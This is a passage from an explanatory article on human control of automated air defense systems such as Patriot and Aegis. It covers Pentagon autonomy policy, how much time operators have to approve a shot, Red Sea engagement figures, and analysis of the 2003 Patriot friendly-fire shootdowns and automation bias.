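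These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Hawley has firsthand knowledge of Patriot but does not discuss Aegis, while Kahn and colleagues compare the two systems using manuals, which may describe an automatic mode in the same words whether a crew can adjust two conditions or twenty. A system's design probably limits how selective a crew can be, and policy determines how close the crew comes to that limit. For example, a Navy captain who wrote one broad Auto-Special rule and left it on would have something close to Patriot's automatic mode.

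*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, focuses mainly on design. It argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a military has fielded a system, and that developers should justify their design choices before the government awards a contract. Patriot partly supports this argument, since the Army was still using logic from the 1970s in 2003. But after 2003 the Army added oversight to Patriot's chain of command and taught operators to question the system's classifications, all on equipment already in the field.

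Hawley thinks a saturation attack with ballistic missiles clearly requires automatic operation, because operators would be overwhelmed if they insisted on approving each shot. He also warns that operators can trust the system too little and keep it from acting when necessary.

### Approving a rule instead of a track

A standing approval moves the human decision from when a track appears to when someone writes the rule or switches it on, which changes what that person can know when deciding.

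The captain in the Aegis example may have hours to think, and can consult pilots, intelligence officers and lawyers. The captain knows where friendly aircraft are supposed to fly and what weapons the enemy has, and could test the rule on a day of recorded air traffic to count how many friendly aircraft it would have fired on. An operator who has a minute to decide on a track can do none of this. A careful rule may therefore reflect more human judgment than a quick press of "engage".

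But the captain approves a description without having seen the objects that will match it. When the rule is turned on, nobody can know whether a particular pilot will return off course with a broken transponder.

The captain can at least estimate how often this will happen. Suppose that 200 friendly flights a day pass near the ship. In 1 percent of them the transponder does not answer, and 5 percent fly low, fast and close enough to meet the rule's other conditions. If these two things are unrelated, the expected number of friendly flights that meet the whole rule is

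$$200 \times 0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.1 \text{ per day.}$$

If the rule stays on for ten days, the expected number of matches is one, and the chance of at least one match is about 63 percent. If the captain switches the rule on for only one hour during an attack, the expected number is about 0.004. How long the rule stays on matters as much as its conditions, and an alert operator with a veto would reduce the danger further.

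The estimate no longer holds if the fault is in the ship's own IFF equipment. Then no friendly aircraft appears to answer, the 1 percent becomes 100 percent, and ten friendly flights a day meet the rule. The captain cannot foresee such a fault when activating the rule, so someone has to notice it later and switch the rule off.

The main weakness of a standing approval is that it stays in force after its assumptions about the enemy, the friendly aircraft and the ship's equipment have stopped being true. An operator who approves shots one at a time can at least check before each one whether something has changed. A standing approval has no such built-in check, so the captain has to arrange one in advance, for instance by having the approval lapse at the end of each watch unless the next watch renews it.

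### What the Pentagon's directive allows

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets American policy on such weapons. It replaced a first version from 2012 and divides weapons according to who selects the target.

A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The computer may find, track, identify and rank the targets and time the shot, as long as the operator controls which ones the weapon engages. Patriot's semi-automatic mode and Aegis under Auto SM appear to fit this description.

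An *autonomous* weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. *Operator-supervised* weapons are autonomous weapons designed so that an operator can step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. Patriot's automatic mode and Auto-Special are both operator-supervised.

Under the directive, a captain who writes or approves an Auto-Special rule has not selected a target, even though the rule describes the targets. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific target group, but a general class of targets or a type of aircraft does not.

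Autonomous weapons normally need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

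The directive exempts weapons like Patriot and Aegis from these reviews if their intended use meets several conditions together:

- An operator supervises the weapon.
- The weapon selects and engages "materiel" targets, which means equipment and not people.
- Its purpose is local defense against attempted time-critical or saturation attacks.
- It defends an installation with personnel or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board.

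The defense may be networked, so the weapon does not have to be at the place it protects. A separate exemption covers the defense of remotely piloted and autonomous vehicles. The directive leaves the definition of "materiel" to the Pentagon's dictionary, and its own text does not specify how to treat crewed aircraft.

*Ethical Autonomy Working Paper*, a 2015 study, counted at least 30 countries with defenses that could fire under human supervision when an attack came too quickly for a person to respond.

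An exempt weapon must still satisfy the rest of the directive. The Pentagon has to test it under realistic conditions and train its operators, and its screens must clearly show which actions the operator needs to take and which the system will take by itself. A commander who wants to use the weapon outside the exempt purposes needs specific approval. Every weapon under the directive must also allow "appropriate levels of human judgment".

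The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. It also sets no limit on how long a crew may leave an automatic mode on, and no minimum time for the operator to intervene. Hawley writes that nobody clearly defined an earlier air defense requirement for "positive human control", and that officials would declare it met by little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station". The directive's rules on testing, training and screens are more concrete, and are probably a better safeguard than its general wording.

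A former official whose office rewrote the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons recalls in War on the Rocks that many people in the department mistakenly believed the 2012 version prohibited such weapons. By 2012, Patriot and Aegis had been able to fire automatically for decades.

### Revisions since 2023

In June 2026 President Trump directed the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster, Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. The presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, the Argentine outlet Formosa Deportiva's version of a Bloomberg report.

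The 2023 definitions were still under debate in late July, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating them instead of replacing them. No new text seems to have been published by early October 2026. The parts of a new version that would matter most for air defense are the exemption for time-critical and saturation attacks and the sentence saying that a general class of targets does not count as a selected group.

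The lack of a public text is only weak evidence that nothing has changed. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, drawing on the same Bloomberg reporting, says that in April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine on choosing targets without announcing it. The doctrine describes an expected move from systems in which a person initiates each action to systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That statement is consistent with Patriot's automatic mode only if "AI" excludes older, rule-based automation or if firing an interceptor does not count as a critical decision.

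## How much time there is to approve a shot

The Pentagon exempts systems like Patriot and Aegis from its special reviews because some attacks may come too fast for a person to approve each shot. Whether a particular attack is too fast depends mostly on distances and speeds, so a crew can work out much of the answer in advance.

### The time budget

The clock starts when the radar detects a threat. It stops at the last useful launch, the latest moment at which an interceptor can still reach the threat before it gets too close. In between, the computer needs time to get from the first echo to a recommended shot. The operator has whatever is left:

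$$T = \frac{D-K}{v} - \frac{K}{u} - M$$

- *T* is the time left for the operator.
- *D* is the distance at which the radar detects the threat, and *K* is the closest distance at which the defenders are willing to destroy it.
- *v* is the threat's speed, and *u* is the interceptor's average speed.
- *M* is the machine's processing time.

The first term is the time the threat takes to fly from *D* to *K*, and the second is the interceptor's flight time to *K*. The interceptor's speed is an average because interceptors start from rest and may not fly straight. Military Times' *Patriot air defense interception is costly* (2026) describes the PAC-3, one of Patriot's interceptors, as shooting upward before turning toward the target.

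In an example with invented numbers, a ship's radar stands 15 meters above the water, and a missile flying at 5 meters comes over the horizon about 25 kilometers away. It travels at 300 meters a second, and the captain wants it destroyed by the time it is 8 kilometers away. An interceptor averaging 1,000 meters a second takes 8 seconds to fly that far, while the missile covers 2.4 kilometers. The interceptor therefore has to launch by the time the missile is 10.4 kilometers away, about 49 seconds after detection. If the computer needs 10 of those seconds to recommend the shot, the operator has 39 to approve it.

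The operator's share shrinks quickly as the missile gets faster. The last column assumes that each approval takes 8 seconds.

| Missile speed (m/s) | Missile's distance at last useful launch | Detection to last useful launch | Left for the operator | Approvals that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10.4 km | 49 s | 39 s | 4 |
| 450 | 11.6 km | 30 s | 20 s | 2 |
| 600 | 12.8 km | 20 s | 10 s | 1 |
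| 900 | 15.2 km | 11 s | 1 s | 0 |

Tripling the missile's speed takes away nearly all of the operator's time, because the interceptor's flight and the computer's processing take as long as before. For the same reason, small delays elsewhere can use up much of the operator's time when the missile is fast. Against a missile flying 600 meters a second, five more seconds of processing would cut that time in half.

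The budget also assumes a single shot. If the crew wants to shoot, look and shoot again, and needs 5 seconds to see whether the first interceptor hit, that interceptor has to launch by the time the slowest missile in the table is about 15.5 kilometers away. This leaves the operator 22 seconds to decide instead of 39. If the decision takes longer, the crew won't have time to check the first shot and fire again.

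Earlier detection gives the operator more time. With tracking data from an aircraft that sees the same missile at 60 kilometers, the operator has about 155 seconds. This extra time depends on the sensors working. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser had to reduce its radar coverage for a helicopter landing until shortly before the cruiser fired. The radar aircraft overhead was also having radar trouble at the time.

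### Several threats at once

An operator who needs 8 seconds for each approval can approve shots at 7.5 tracks a minute. If six of the slow missiles come over the horizon together, however, all six interceptors have to launch within the same 49 seconds. Six approvals would take 48 seconds, but the operator has time for only four, so the ship fires at four missiles and leaves the other two to its last defenses. A second operator would raise the number of approvals to eight if the two divide the tracks between them, but it would stay at four if they check each other's decisions.

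If a missile arrives every 6 seconds and the operator takes 8 seconds to approve each shot, the operator falls 2 seconds further behind with each missile. The first sixteen approvals still come in time, but the seventeenth is late. The crew would seem to be keeping up for more than two minutes.

Under a veto, the operator still takes as long to read each track and can examine only four in 39 seconds, but the system also fires at the other two. When six missiles are coming, this is clearly better for the ship, so crews move to veto or standing approval under saturation.

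They lose the check on the unexamined shots. If one of the six tracks is a friendly jet and the operator examines four in random order, there is a one-in-three chance that nobody looks at the jet before the system fires. With twenty tracks and four examined, the chance rises to 80 percent. Under standing approval, nobody has to examine any of the tracks.

A good operator with a veto would examine the doubtful tracks first, such as one that is a little too high and slow for a missile and is coming from the direction of the carrier. But an operator who works down the computer's ranking from the top may use all four looks on obvious missiles.

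The time an operator has to veto a shot also depends on when the system fires. If it fires as soon as its 10 seconds of processing are over, the operator has no time to stop the launch and can only give the "hold fire" order during the interceptor's flight of about 17 seconds. If it waits until the last useful moment to launch, the operator has the full 39 seconds, but there is no time for a second shot. If the designers have built this choice into the firing logic, operators cannot change it during an attack.

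A crew may spend much less time reviewing a shot than it has. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes a Patriot culture before 2003 of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". A crew trained that way may approve a shot in 3 seconds when it has 30. Hawley also notes that Patriot operators gradually became supervisors of a machine as the Army added automation to handle harder threats, but training and procedures did not change to match.

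### Decision times from the Red Sea and after

In late 2023, the Houthis, the armed group that controls much of Yemen, began firing drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles at ships in and around the Red Sea. Several American officers have said publicly how long their crews had to respond.

The best-known figure comes from a February 2024 broadcast of CBS's *60 Minutes*, transcribed in Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, deputy commander of American forces in the Middle East, said that a destroyer captain facing an anti-ship ballistic missile has "about 9 to 15 seconds" to decide whether to shoot. Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS Mason, gave the same figure and said his ship could detect such missiles "one to two minutes out".

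By these figures, the captain gets between about a thirteenth and a quarter of the time the missile is in view. Cooper put the missile's speed at about 3,000 miles an hour, or 1.3 kilometers a second, so a missile one minute out is about 80 kilometers away. If the missile must be destroyed by 20 kilometers, the formula, with the invented interceptor and processing time from the worked case, leaves about 15 seconds for a missile one minute out and about 75 seconds for one two minutes out. Either the captains were describing the harder cases, or other people in the Combat Information Center use much of the time before the captain is asked.

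Commander Jeremy Robertson, who captained USS Carney, gave a slightly wider range in May 2024. He told reporters that the process takes "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*). In that time, the crew had to determine whether the missile was inbound and within reach, and then make sure nobody was on deck. Robertson's figure seems to cover the whole crew's work, while Cooper and Smith were talking about the captain's decision.

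None of the officers said these figures were measured from the ships' logs, and the figures may agree closely partly because the officers briefed the press in a similar way. They apply only to ballistic missiles, the fastest weapons the ships faced. The operator in the worked case would have more than five minutes against a propeller drone flying at 50 meters a second.

With the extra time, a crew can consider which weapon to use as well as whether to fire. CBS News' *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission* reports that some missiles costing up to $4 million each were used to shoot down drones that could cost about $10,000. Robertson said the Carney's crew found some targets predictable enough to engage with the ship's five-inch gun, which saved interceptors.

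Cruise missiles also left little time to respond when the outer defenses failed to stop them. Ziezulewicz (2024) reported in *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* that one came that close to the destroyer in January 2024 before the ship's Phalanx gun destroyed it. Style Magazine's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*, a repost of a CNN report, says that destroyers had previously intercepted such missiles at eight miles or more. A missile flying at 300 meters a second covers the distance from eight miles to one nautical mile in about 37 seconds, and is then 6 seconds from the ship. The Phalanx is an automated gun meant for those last seconds, when it is no longer realistic for a person to approve each shot.

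On average, the attacks came far too slowly to overwhelm the ships. The busiest day Robertson mentioned for the Carney was October 19, 2023, when it faced 19 threats. On December 26, the destroyer USS Laboon and Navy fighters shot down 17 drones and missiles in ten hours, or one every 35 minutes. One operator could easily have reviewed attacks at that pace, although the average doesn't show how many arrived together. The speed of individual ballistic missiles was probably a harder problem for these crews than the number of attacks.

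The Gettysburg shootdown also suggests that human review can fail for reasons other than lack of time. The cruiser fired two missiles at two American jets between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. and targeted a third jet without firing, according to *Five minutes of chaos*, a news account of the Navy's investigation. One person spending 8 seconds on each track could have examined all three in less than half a minute. But the watchstanders did not know that the IFF equipment was failing, so looking longer at the same screen might not have helped. Other crews have had more time and still made the wrong decision. In 1988, the cruiser Vincennes tracked an Iranian airliner for several minutes before shooting it down.

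On land, the clearest public figure comes from Iran's missile attack on Al Udeid, an air base in Qatar, in June 2025. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the Patriot crews knew they would have "approximately two minutes, 120 seconds, to either succeed or fail". That was the time for the whole engagement, in which the crews fired repeatedly, so it cannot be compared directly with a captain's 9 to 15 seconds for one shot. Patriot can also engage ballistic missiles automatically, so the crews may have spent some of the two minutes supervising the system instead of approving shots.

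Caine's account also includes decisions made before the 120 seconds began. Higher headquarters had ordered the batteries to point north, and soldiers outside had turned a key that gave control of the missiles to a lieutenant in the control vehicle. TWZ's *Largest Patriot Salvo In U.S. Military History* also describes the turning of the key. Doing either of these things after detection would have used up part of the 120 seconds.

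American ships saw much heavier fighting during the 2026 war with Iran. *After 40 days of combat, Navy destroyer returns home* (Hlad, 2026) reports that USS Frank E. Petersen Jr. warded off scores of Iranian missiles and drones. The ship's work included defending Navy forces against ballistic missiles (Nieberg, 2026, *USS Frank E. Petersen Jr. comes home after 10 months at sea*). As of early October 2026, no ship's crew from that war seems to have published a decision time, so the figures from 2024 remain the best available for ships.

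### Automation that steps up and down with the load

The system could require approval when the operator has enough time and allow only a veto when there isn't enough. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, propose something close to this for attacks with hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, and for defense against them. They want people to approve actions by default ("management by consent"), except when the available time approaches zero. Requiring approval keeps operators engaged and reduces automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking.

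The proposal's advantage is that the machine fires without approval only while it has to. If a friendly jet returns an hour after the attack, an operator again has to approve any shot at it. The proposal comes from a human-factors engineering company and includes a plan for a testbed, but no results.

The main difficulty is that changing modes uses up time the operator needs for approving shots. Suppose the operator needs 6 seconds to realize there are too many tracks, switch to the veto and tell the rest of the crew. Against the six missiles at 300 meters a second, the operator could approve two shots, switch, and still examine two more tracks before the last useful launch. At 450 meters a second, two approvals leave less than 4 seconds, which is too little time to switch. At 900, there is no time to switch at all. A crew therefore has time to change modes against slow missiles, but against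 the fastest ones it has to choose the mode before the radar detects anything.

The computer could make the switch itself, for example when more than four tracks are inbound. This saves the 6 seconds, but the approval requirement then depends on the track count. Clutter or one aircraft that shows up as two tracks could push the count over the limit, and the system would drop the requirement when its picture was least reliable. An enemy could also trigger the switch on purpose with a few cheap drones while friendly jets were in the air.

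An abrupt switch can also leave people unsure who is in control. An operator who thinks the system is waiting for approval may let it shoot at a jet, while one who thinks it is firing on its own may let a missile through. Cowen and Williams warn about "brittle" automation, which compensates for a problem until it crosses a threshold and fails suddenly. In their example, an unmanned boat uses more and more engine power to hold its position against a strong current or with seaweed in its propeller. Its operator needs to know that it is compensating, and how fast the problem is growing, before it runs out of power. The equivalent in air defense would be a display that shows the growing backlog of shots awaiting approval and warns the crew some seconds before automatic fire begins.

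Returning to human approval is also difficult, because the operator has to work out which tracks already have interceptors in flight and which the system was about to engage. Cowen and Williams say that how supervisors can take back control without slowing the response still needs detailed study. They point to an earlier experimental display for ship defense teams that showed finished, current and upcoming tasks as icons, which might make the handover easier. A separate, lower limit for returning to approval, for example two tracks for a full minute, would keep the system from switching back and forth between modes.

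Crews can avoid some of this by changing modes when they get a warning instead of when the load rises. Rear Admiral Marc Miguez, who commanded a carrier group in the Red Sea, told CBS that early in the deployment a missile attack often came 5 or 10 minutes after his ships detected a Houthi reconnaissance drone. That is enough time for a captain to consult the air wing, choose a rule and tell the whole watch. But warnings can be false, and a crew that switches for each one may spend most of the day in automatic mode.

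Another option is to require approval based on a track's speed, so that nobody has to change modes during the attack. In the worked case, there is no longer time for a single 8-second approval once a missile flies faster than about 650 meters a second. A captain could let an Aegis rule fire automatically at anything faster and require approval for everything else. Few friendly aircraft would fly that fast at low altitude. But the rule doesn't help against a large group of slow missiles, and like Patriot's split between ballistic missiles and aircraft, it fails when the computer misjudges the track.

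## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the American-led invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado bomber and an American F/A-18 fighter, killing three airmen. Both shots began with a mistaken classification, and soldiers had some chance to stop each one. Several boards investigated, so the public record is fuller than for most such accidents, but much of the detail is still classified and the accounts disagree on some important points.

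Patriot's main job in Iraq was to intercept ballistic missiles. According to the public summary of a Patriot study by the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the secretary of defense, the batteries had no assigned role against aircraft but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. If the computer classified an aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, the crew could therefore fire on its own authority.

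### The Tornado

The Tornado, ZG710, was the second aircraft of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait in the early hours of March 23, local time. The pilot had just begun to descend and was at 17,938 feet (about 5.5 kilometers) when the interceptor hit. The pilot and navigator died instantly.

The fullest public account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry. The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly at the battery. The system sent an IFF query and received no answer, and the crew launched.

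The Board found that the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad. They covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The Board wanted much tighter criteria, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Such criteria would probably have prevented the Tornado from being shot down, but Patriot might then have failed to recognize a type that Iraq had acquired in secret.

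The missing IFF reply gave the crew no evidence beyond the computer's classification, though they may have thought it did. A missing reply was already one of the characteristics the computer used to recognize hostile missiles.

ZG710's transponder had passed a ground check before the engines started, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had reported no fault. But the Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any IFF interrogation during the mission. It thought a power supply failure was the most likely cause and learned that some such failures gave no warning in the cockpit. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times. Procedures existed for flying home without IFF, but the crew could use them only if they knew it had failed.

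The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, was working, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The Board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. It is unclear how much the codes would have helped, because a transponder without power would probably not have answered in any mode.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighboring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The Board thought that a crew with that picture would have been more likely to recognize ZG710 as a friendly aircraft with broken IFF. The weak connection may also explain why the battery never received the Mode 1 codes. ZG710 followed the published speeds and heights for returning aircraft,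 but the planners who wrote those procedures had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

Investigators for U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules of engagement without negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British Board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but listed the rules themselves among the causes, because they were too weak to keep a crew from firing at a misclassified friendly aircraft.

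### A minute or ten seconds

The accounts differ widely on how long the crew had to decide whether to engage. The Board put it at about one minute, and Hawley, writing in 2007, put it at less than 10 seconds. A 2004 press report reposted by the AI Incident Database, an online archive of accidents involving automated systems, describes a split-second decision. None of these accounts includes a timeline that would settle the matter.

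Hawley's 10 seconds may be how much of the minute available, by the Board's account, the crew used. This reading fits the Board's finding that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had delayed firing. The crew therefore seems to have fired with time to spare. The Board also noted that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and engage early.

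Hawley's 10-second figure may also be imprecise. It comes from a sentence about ballistic missiles, but the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. He also does not say when the 10 seconds began.

If the crew did have a minute, its quick decision to fire was part of the problem. At an assumed 230 meters a second, the Tornado would have flown 2.3 kilometers in 10 seconds and nearly 14 kilometers in a minute. Waiting the full minute would have given the computer and the crew much more of the flight path to judge. But waiting was also risky, because a real anti-radiation missile could have destroyed the battery's radar in that time.

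### The F/A-18

Soldiers knew about false missile tracks before the invasion. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an investigation for the Dallas television station CBS 11, cites an internal Army report about a Patriot battery in Jordan that had seen such tracks. The Army did not tell the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait about them. Riggs had traveled with another Patriot battalion in Kuwait, and his team saw false tracks there too. Once, an employee of the manufacturer, Raytheon, threw open the door of the operations center and shouted at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. Raytheon's trainer could not get the system to reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practice on them.

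After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley, batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. The system could still classify a track and choose a shot, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

On April 2, Lieutenant Nathan White and another Navy pilot were flying their F/A-18s back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk from the area of Karbala in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the next events from Central Command's summary of its investigation:

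1. A Patriot battery mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile and reported it to the battalion's command center.
2. The command center marked the jet's path as a missile track.
3. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front also mistook the jet for a missile, and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery and the troops it was defending.
4. The command center gave an order to the battery that seemed to be the target, and two interceptors launched.

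The operators became "increasingly confident" because the reports agreed. But the batteries used the same type of radar and software, and the command center relied on the batteries' reports, so the agreement was weak evidence that the reports were correct.

Investigators and experts disagree about what the batteries were tracking. Central Command concluded that the batteries had misidentified the aircraft. Hawley writes that interference between radars had created a track where there was no object. In his account, the PAC-3 interceptor turned on its seeker as it neared the predicted position, detected no missile there and homed on the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby.

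Riggs' unnamed Army sources say that one press of a tab would have displayed the track's speed and shown whether it was flying like a missile or an aircraft. The interceptors launched before anyone could read the data. The check would have worked if the radar was following White's jet, but if interference had created the track, its apparent speed might have looked like a missile's. According to Riggs, the battalion's data recorders were not working, so investigators had little evidence to determine whether the track was real.

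### Why an order to get ready fired the missiles

The tactical director, the officer who managed the battalion's fight from the command center, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". Hawley writes that the officer only wanted to prepare for a possible engagement.

Suppose that the computer has classified a track as a ballistic missile heading for a defended place. The next step depends on two settings:

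| Engagement mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | The system recommends a shot and waits for approval |
| Automatic | No launch | The system fires unless someone stops it |

In semi-automatic mode, an order to ready the launchers is harmless, because an operator still has to approve the shot. In automatic mode, a ready launcher is the last condition the system needs to fire. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Hawley thinks the tactical director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

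The wording of the order also hid what it would do. An operator who approves a shot commands the system to engage a particular track, but this order mentioned only launchers, so nobody who gave or received it had to decide whether the track was a real missile. The tactical director was in the command center, while the batteries were in automatic mode. The crews could see the mode on their equipment, but the instruction they had received was only about launchers.

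The standby arrangement was weak from the start because someone had to lift it whenever a missile seemed to be coming, which was when commanders wanted the second look. It would have been safer to switch the battery to semi-automatic mode before readying the launchers, or to place an "engage hold" on the track. Either step would have taken time that a crew facing a real missile might not have had.

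Central Command also found that soldiers had broken procedure. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes its summary, which says the command center "ordered the targeted battery to launch status" in violation of the procedure for obtaining that status. The summary did not explain the violation. This finding qualifies Hawley's view that the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do.

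An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not ending the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight bias, and Central Command eventually decided that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father said that, according to Navy officials, his son saw the two launches and tried to evade the interceptors, which destroyed his plane in less than 10 seconds. In that time, the tactical director would have had to realize that the system had fired, recognize the mistake and order the missiles stopped.

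### The F-16, and how often Patriot got it wrong

Two days after the Tornado shootdown, the pilot of an American F-16 fired a missile at a Patriot battery because he believed its radar had targeted his plane. He had even less information about the battery than its crew had about him. The missile damaged the radar but injured nobody. The Defense Science Board reported that the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile system, and Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* adds that the Patriot had mistakenly tracked his aircraft.

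Hawley counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the war. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board rated eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. It judged Patriot's missile defense a "substantial success" because none of the missiles Patriot engaged caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot crews did not fire at six other Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land.

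The 18 percent answers only one question, which is how often a Patriot shot was aimed at a friend. It doesn't give the danger to each friendly flight. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, so Patriot shot down one for every 20,500. The two figures are related as follows:

$$\text{share of shots at friendly aircraft} = \frac{Nq}{Nq+M}$$

Here *N* is the number of friendly flights, *q* is the chance that a flight draws a mistaken shot, and *M* is the number of enemy missiles engaged. With *N* = 41,000, *q* = 2/41,000 and *M* = 9, the share is 2/11. If Patriot had engaged 900 missiles, the same error rate would have given a share of about 0.2 percent. With only nine missiles, a share of 1 percent would have required an error rate of about one flight in 450,000.

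A system can have a tiny chance of misjudging any one aircraft and still direct a large part of its fire at friendly aircraft, because there are so few enemy targets. The Defense Science Board similarly argued that even a very rare failure could lead to a shootdown, since it put the number of possible sightings of friendly aircraft by Patriot units in the millions.

The sample is also very small. If the 11 engagements are treated as independent trials, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the share runs from about 2 to 52 percent. The share is evidence that the Army had a serious problem, but it can't be used to predict the rate in another war.

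### How the Army's researchers explained it

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory to look into the shootdowns. He worried that operators were not vigilant, did not understand what their screens showed and had an "absolute trust in automation". Hawley recalls that Vane's first email asked how to keep soldiers alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

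Hawley's team spent the summer and fall of 2004 on what became the Patriot Vigilance project. The researchers read the investigation files, interviewed people around Fort Bliss and watched Patriot crews train, but ran no experiments. Vane had asked them to explain how the air defense branch had reached the point where the incidents were almost inevitable, rather than to reconstruct the incidents again.

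The team's causal model starts with "undisciplined automation". Designers had automated functions without working out what work would be left for the operators, whether they could do it, or how to train them for it. Operators were supposed to handle whatever the system could not.

This might have done less harm if crews had known the system's weaknesses. Several operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but this information never reached training or combat procedures. Developers kept looking for a technical fix, and users still believed that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. After Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991, the Army encouraged crews to trust it "without question".

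Training and staffing made matters worse. The Army's board of inquiry criticized the emphasis on "rote drills" at the expense of judgment. Crews practiced air battles much as they practiced setting up the equipment, by repeating a routine until they could do it well. The Army also often put inexperienced soldiers in key positions at the batteries and in the battalion command centers. In the model, the end result is automation bias, with crews that neither watched the system closely nor questioned its recommendations.

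Other evidence supports parts of this model. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot's tactical control officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills in keeping track of other aircraft had "atrophied". DOT&E reported that the Army had only one flight simulator for the PAC-3 version's main operational test, so it could test only one battery at a time. Such a test could not have shown two batteries and a command center reinforcing one another's mistake, as they did in the F/A-18 case.

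The British Board called the crew that shot down the Tornado "fully trained", possibly meaning only that it had met the requirements of its training program. The Board also noted that the program did not teach crews to recognize false alarms. The Army's investigators objected to the requirements themselves when they called Patriot too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard", so the two findings may not conflict.

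The model has some weaknesses. The team built it after the fact to explain two events, and it includes so many causes that almost any Patriot accident would fit it. Hawley had warned about automatic mode in 1992, so the shootdowns confirmed his earlier view. One of the Army's lead investigators later told him that his old paper had predicted everything that happened.

The Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions in a separate study from August 2003 to June 2004. It identified three main shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. Air defense systems shared too little information, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating method was largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks, which made it a poor match for a war with nine missile engagements and about 41,000 friendly flights.

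In the public summary of its report, the Defense Science Board recommended more operator oversight and control. It used stronger language in the full report, according to unclassified extracts quoted in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006). There it urged the Army to move Patriot toward a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy and to train crews on confusing scenarios that included surprises they had not been briefed on.

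Neither group wanted to return to manual air defense. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco argued in *The Human Side of Automation* (2005) that modern air battles were too complex to fight without automated support. They wanted the final decision to rest with a person who knew enough to reject the computer's advice.

### Does an undertrained crew make a system fully automatic?

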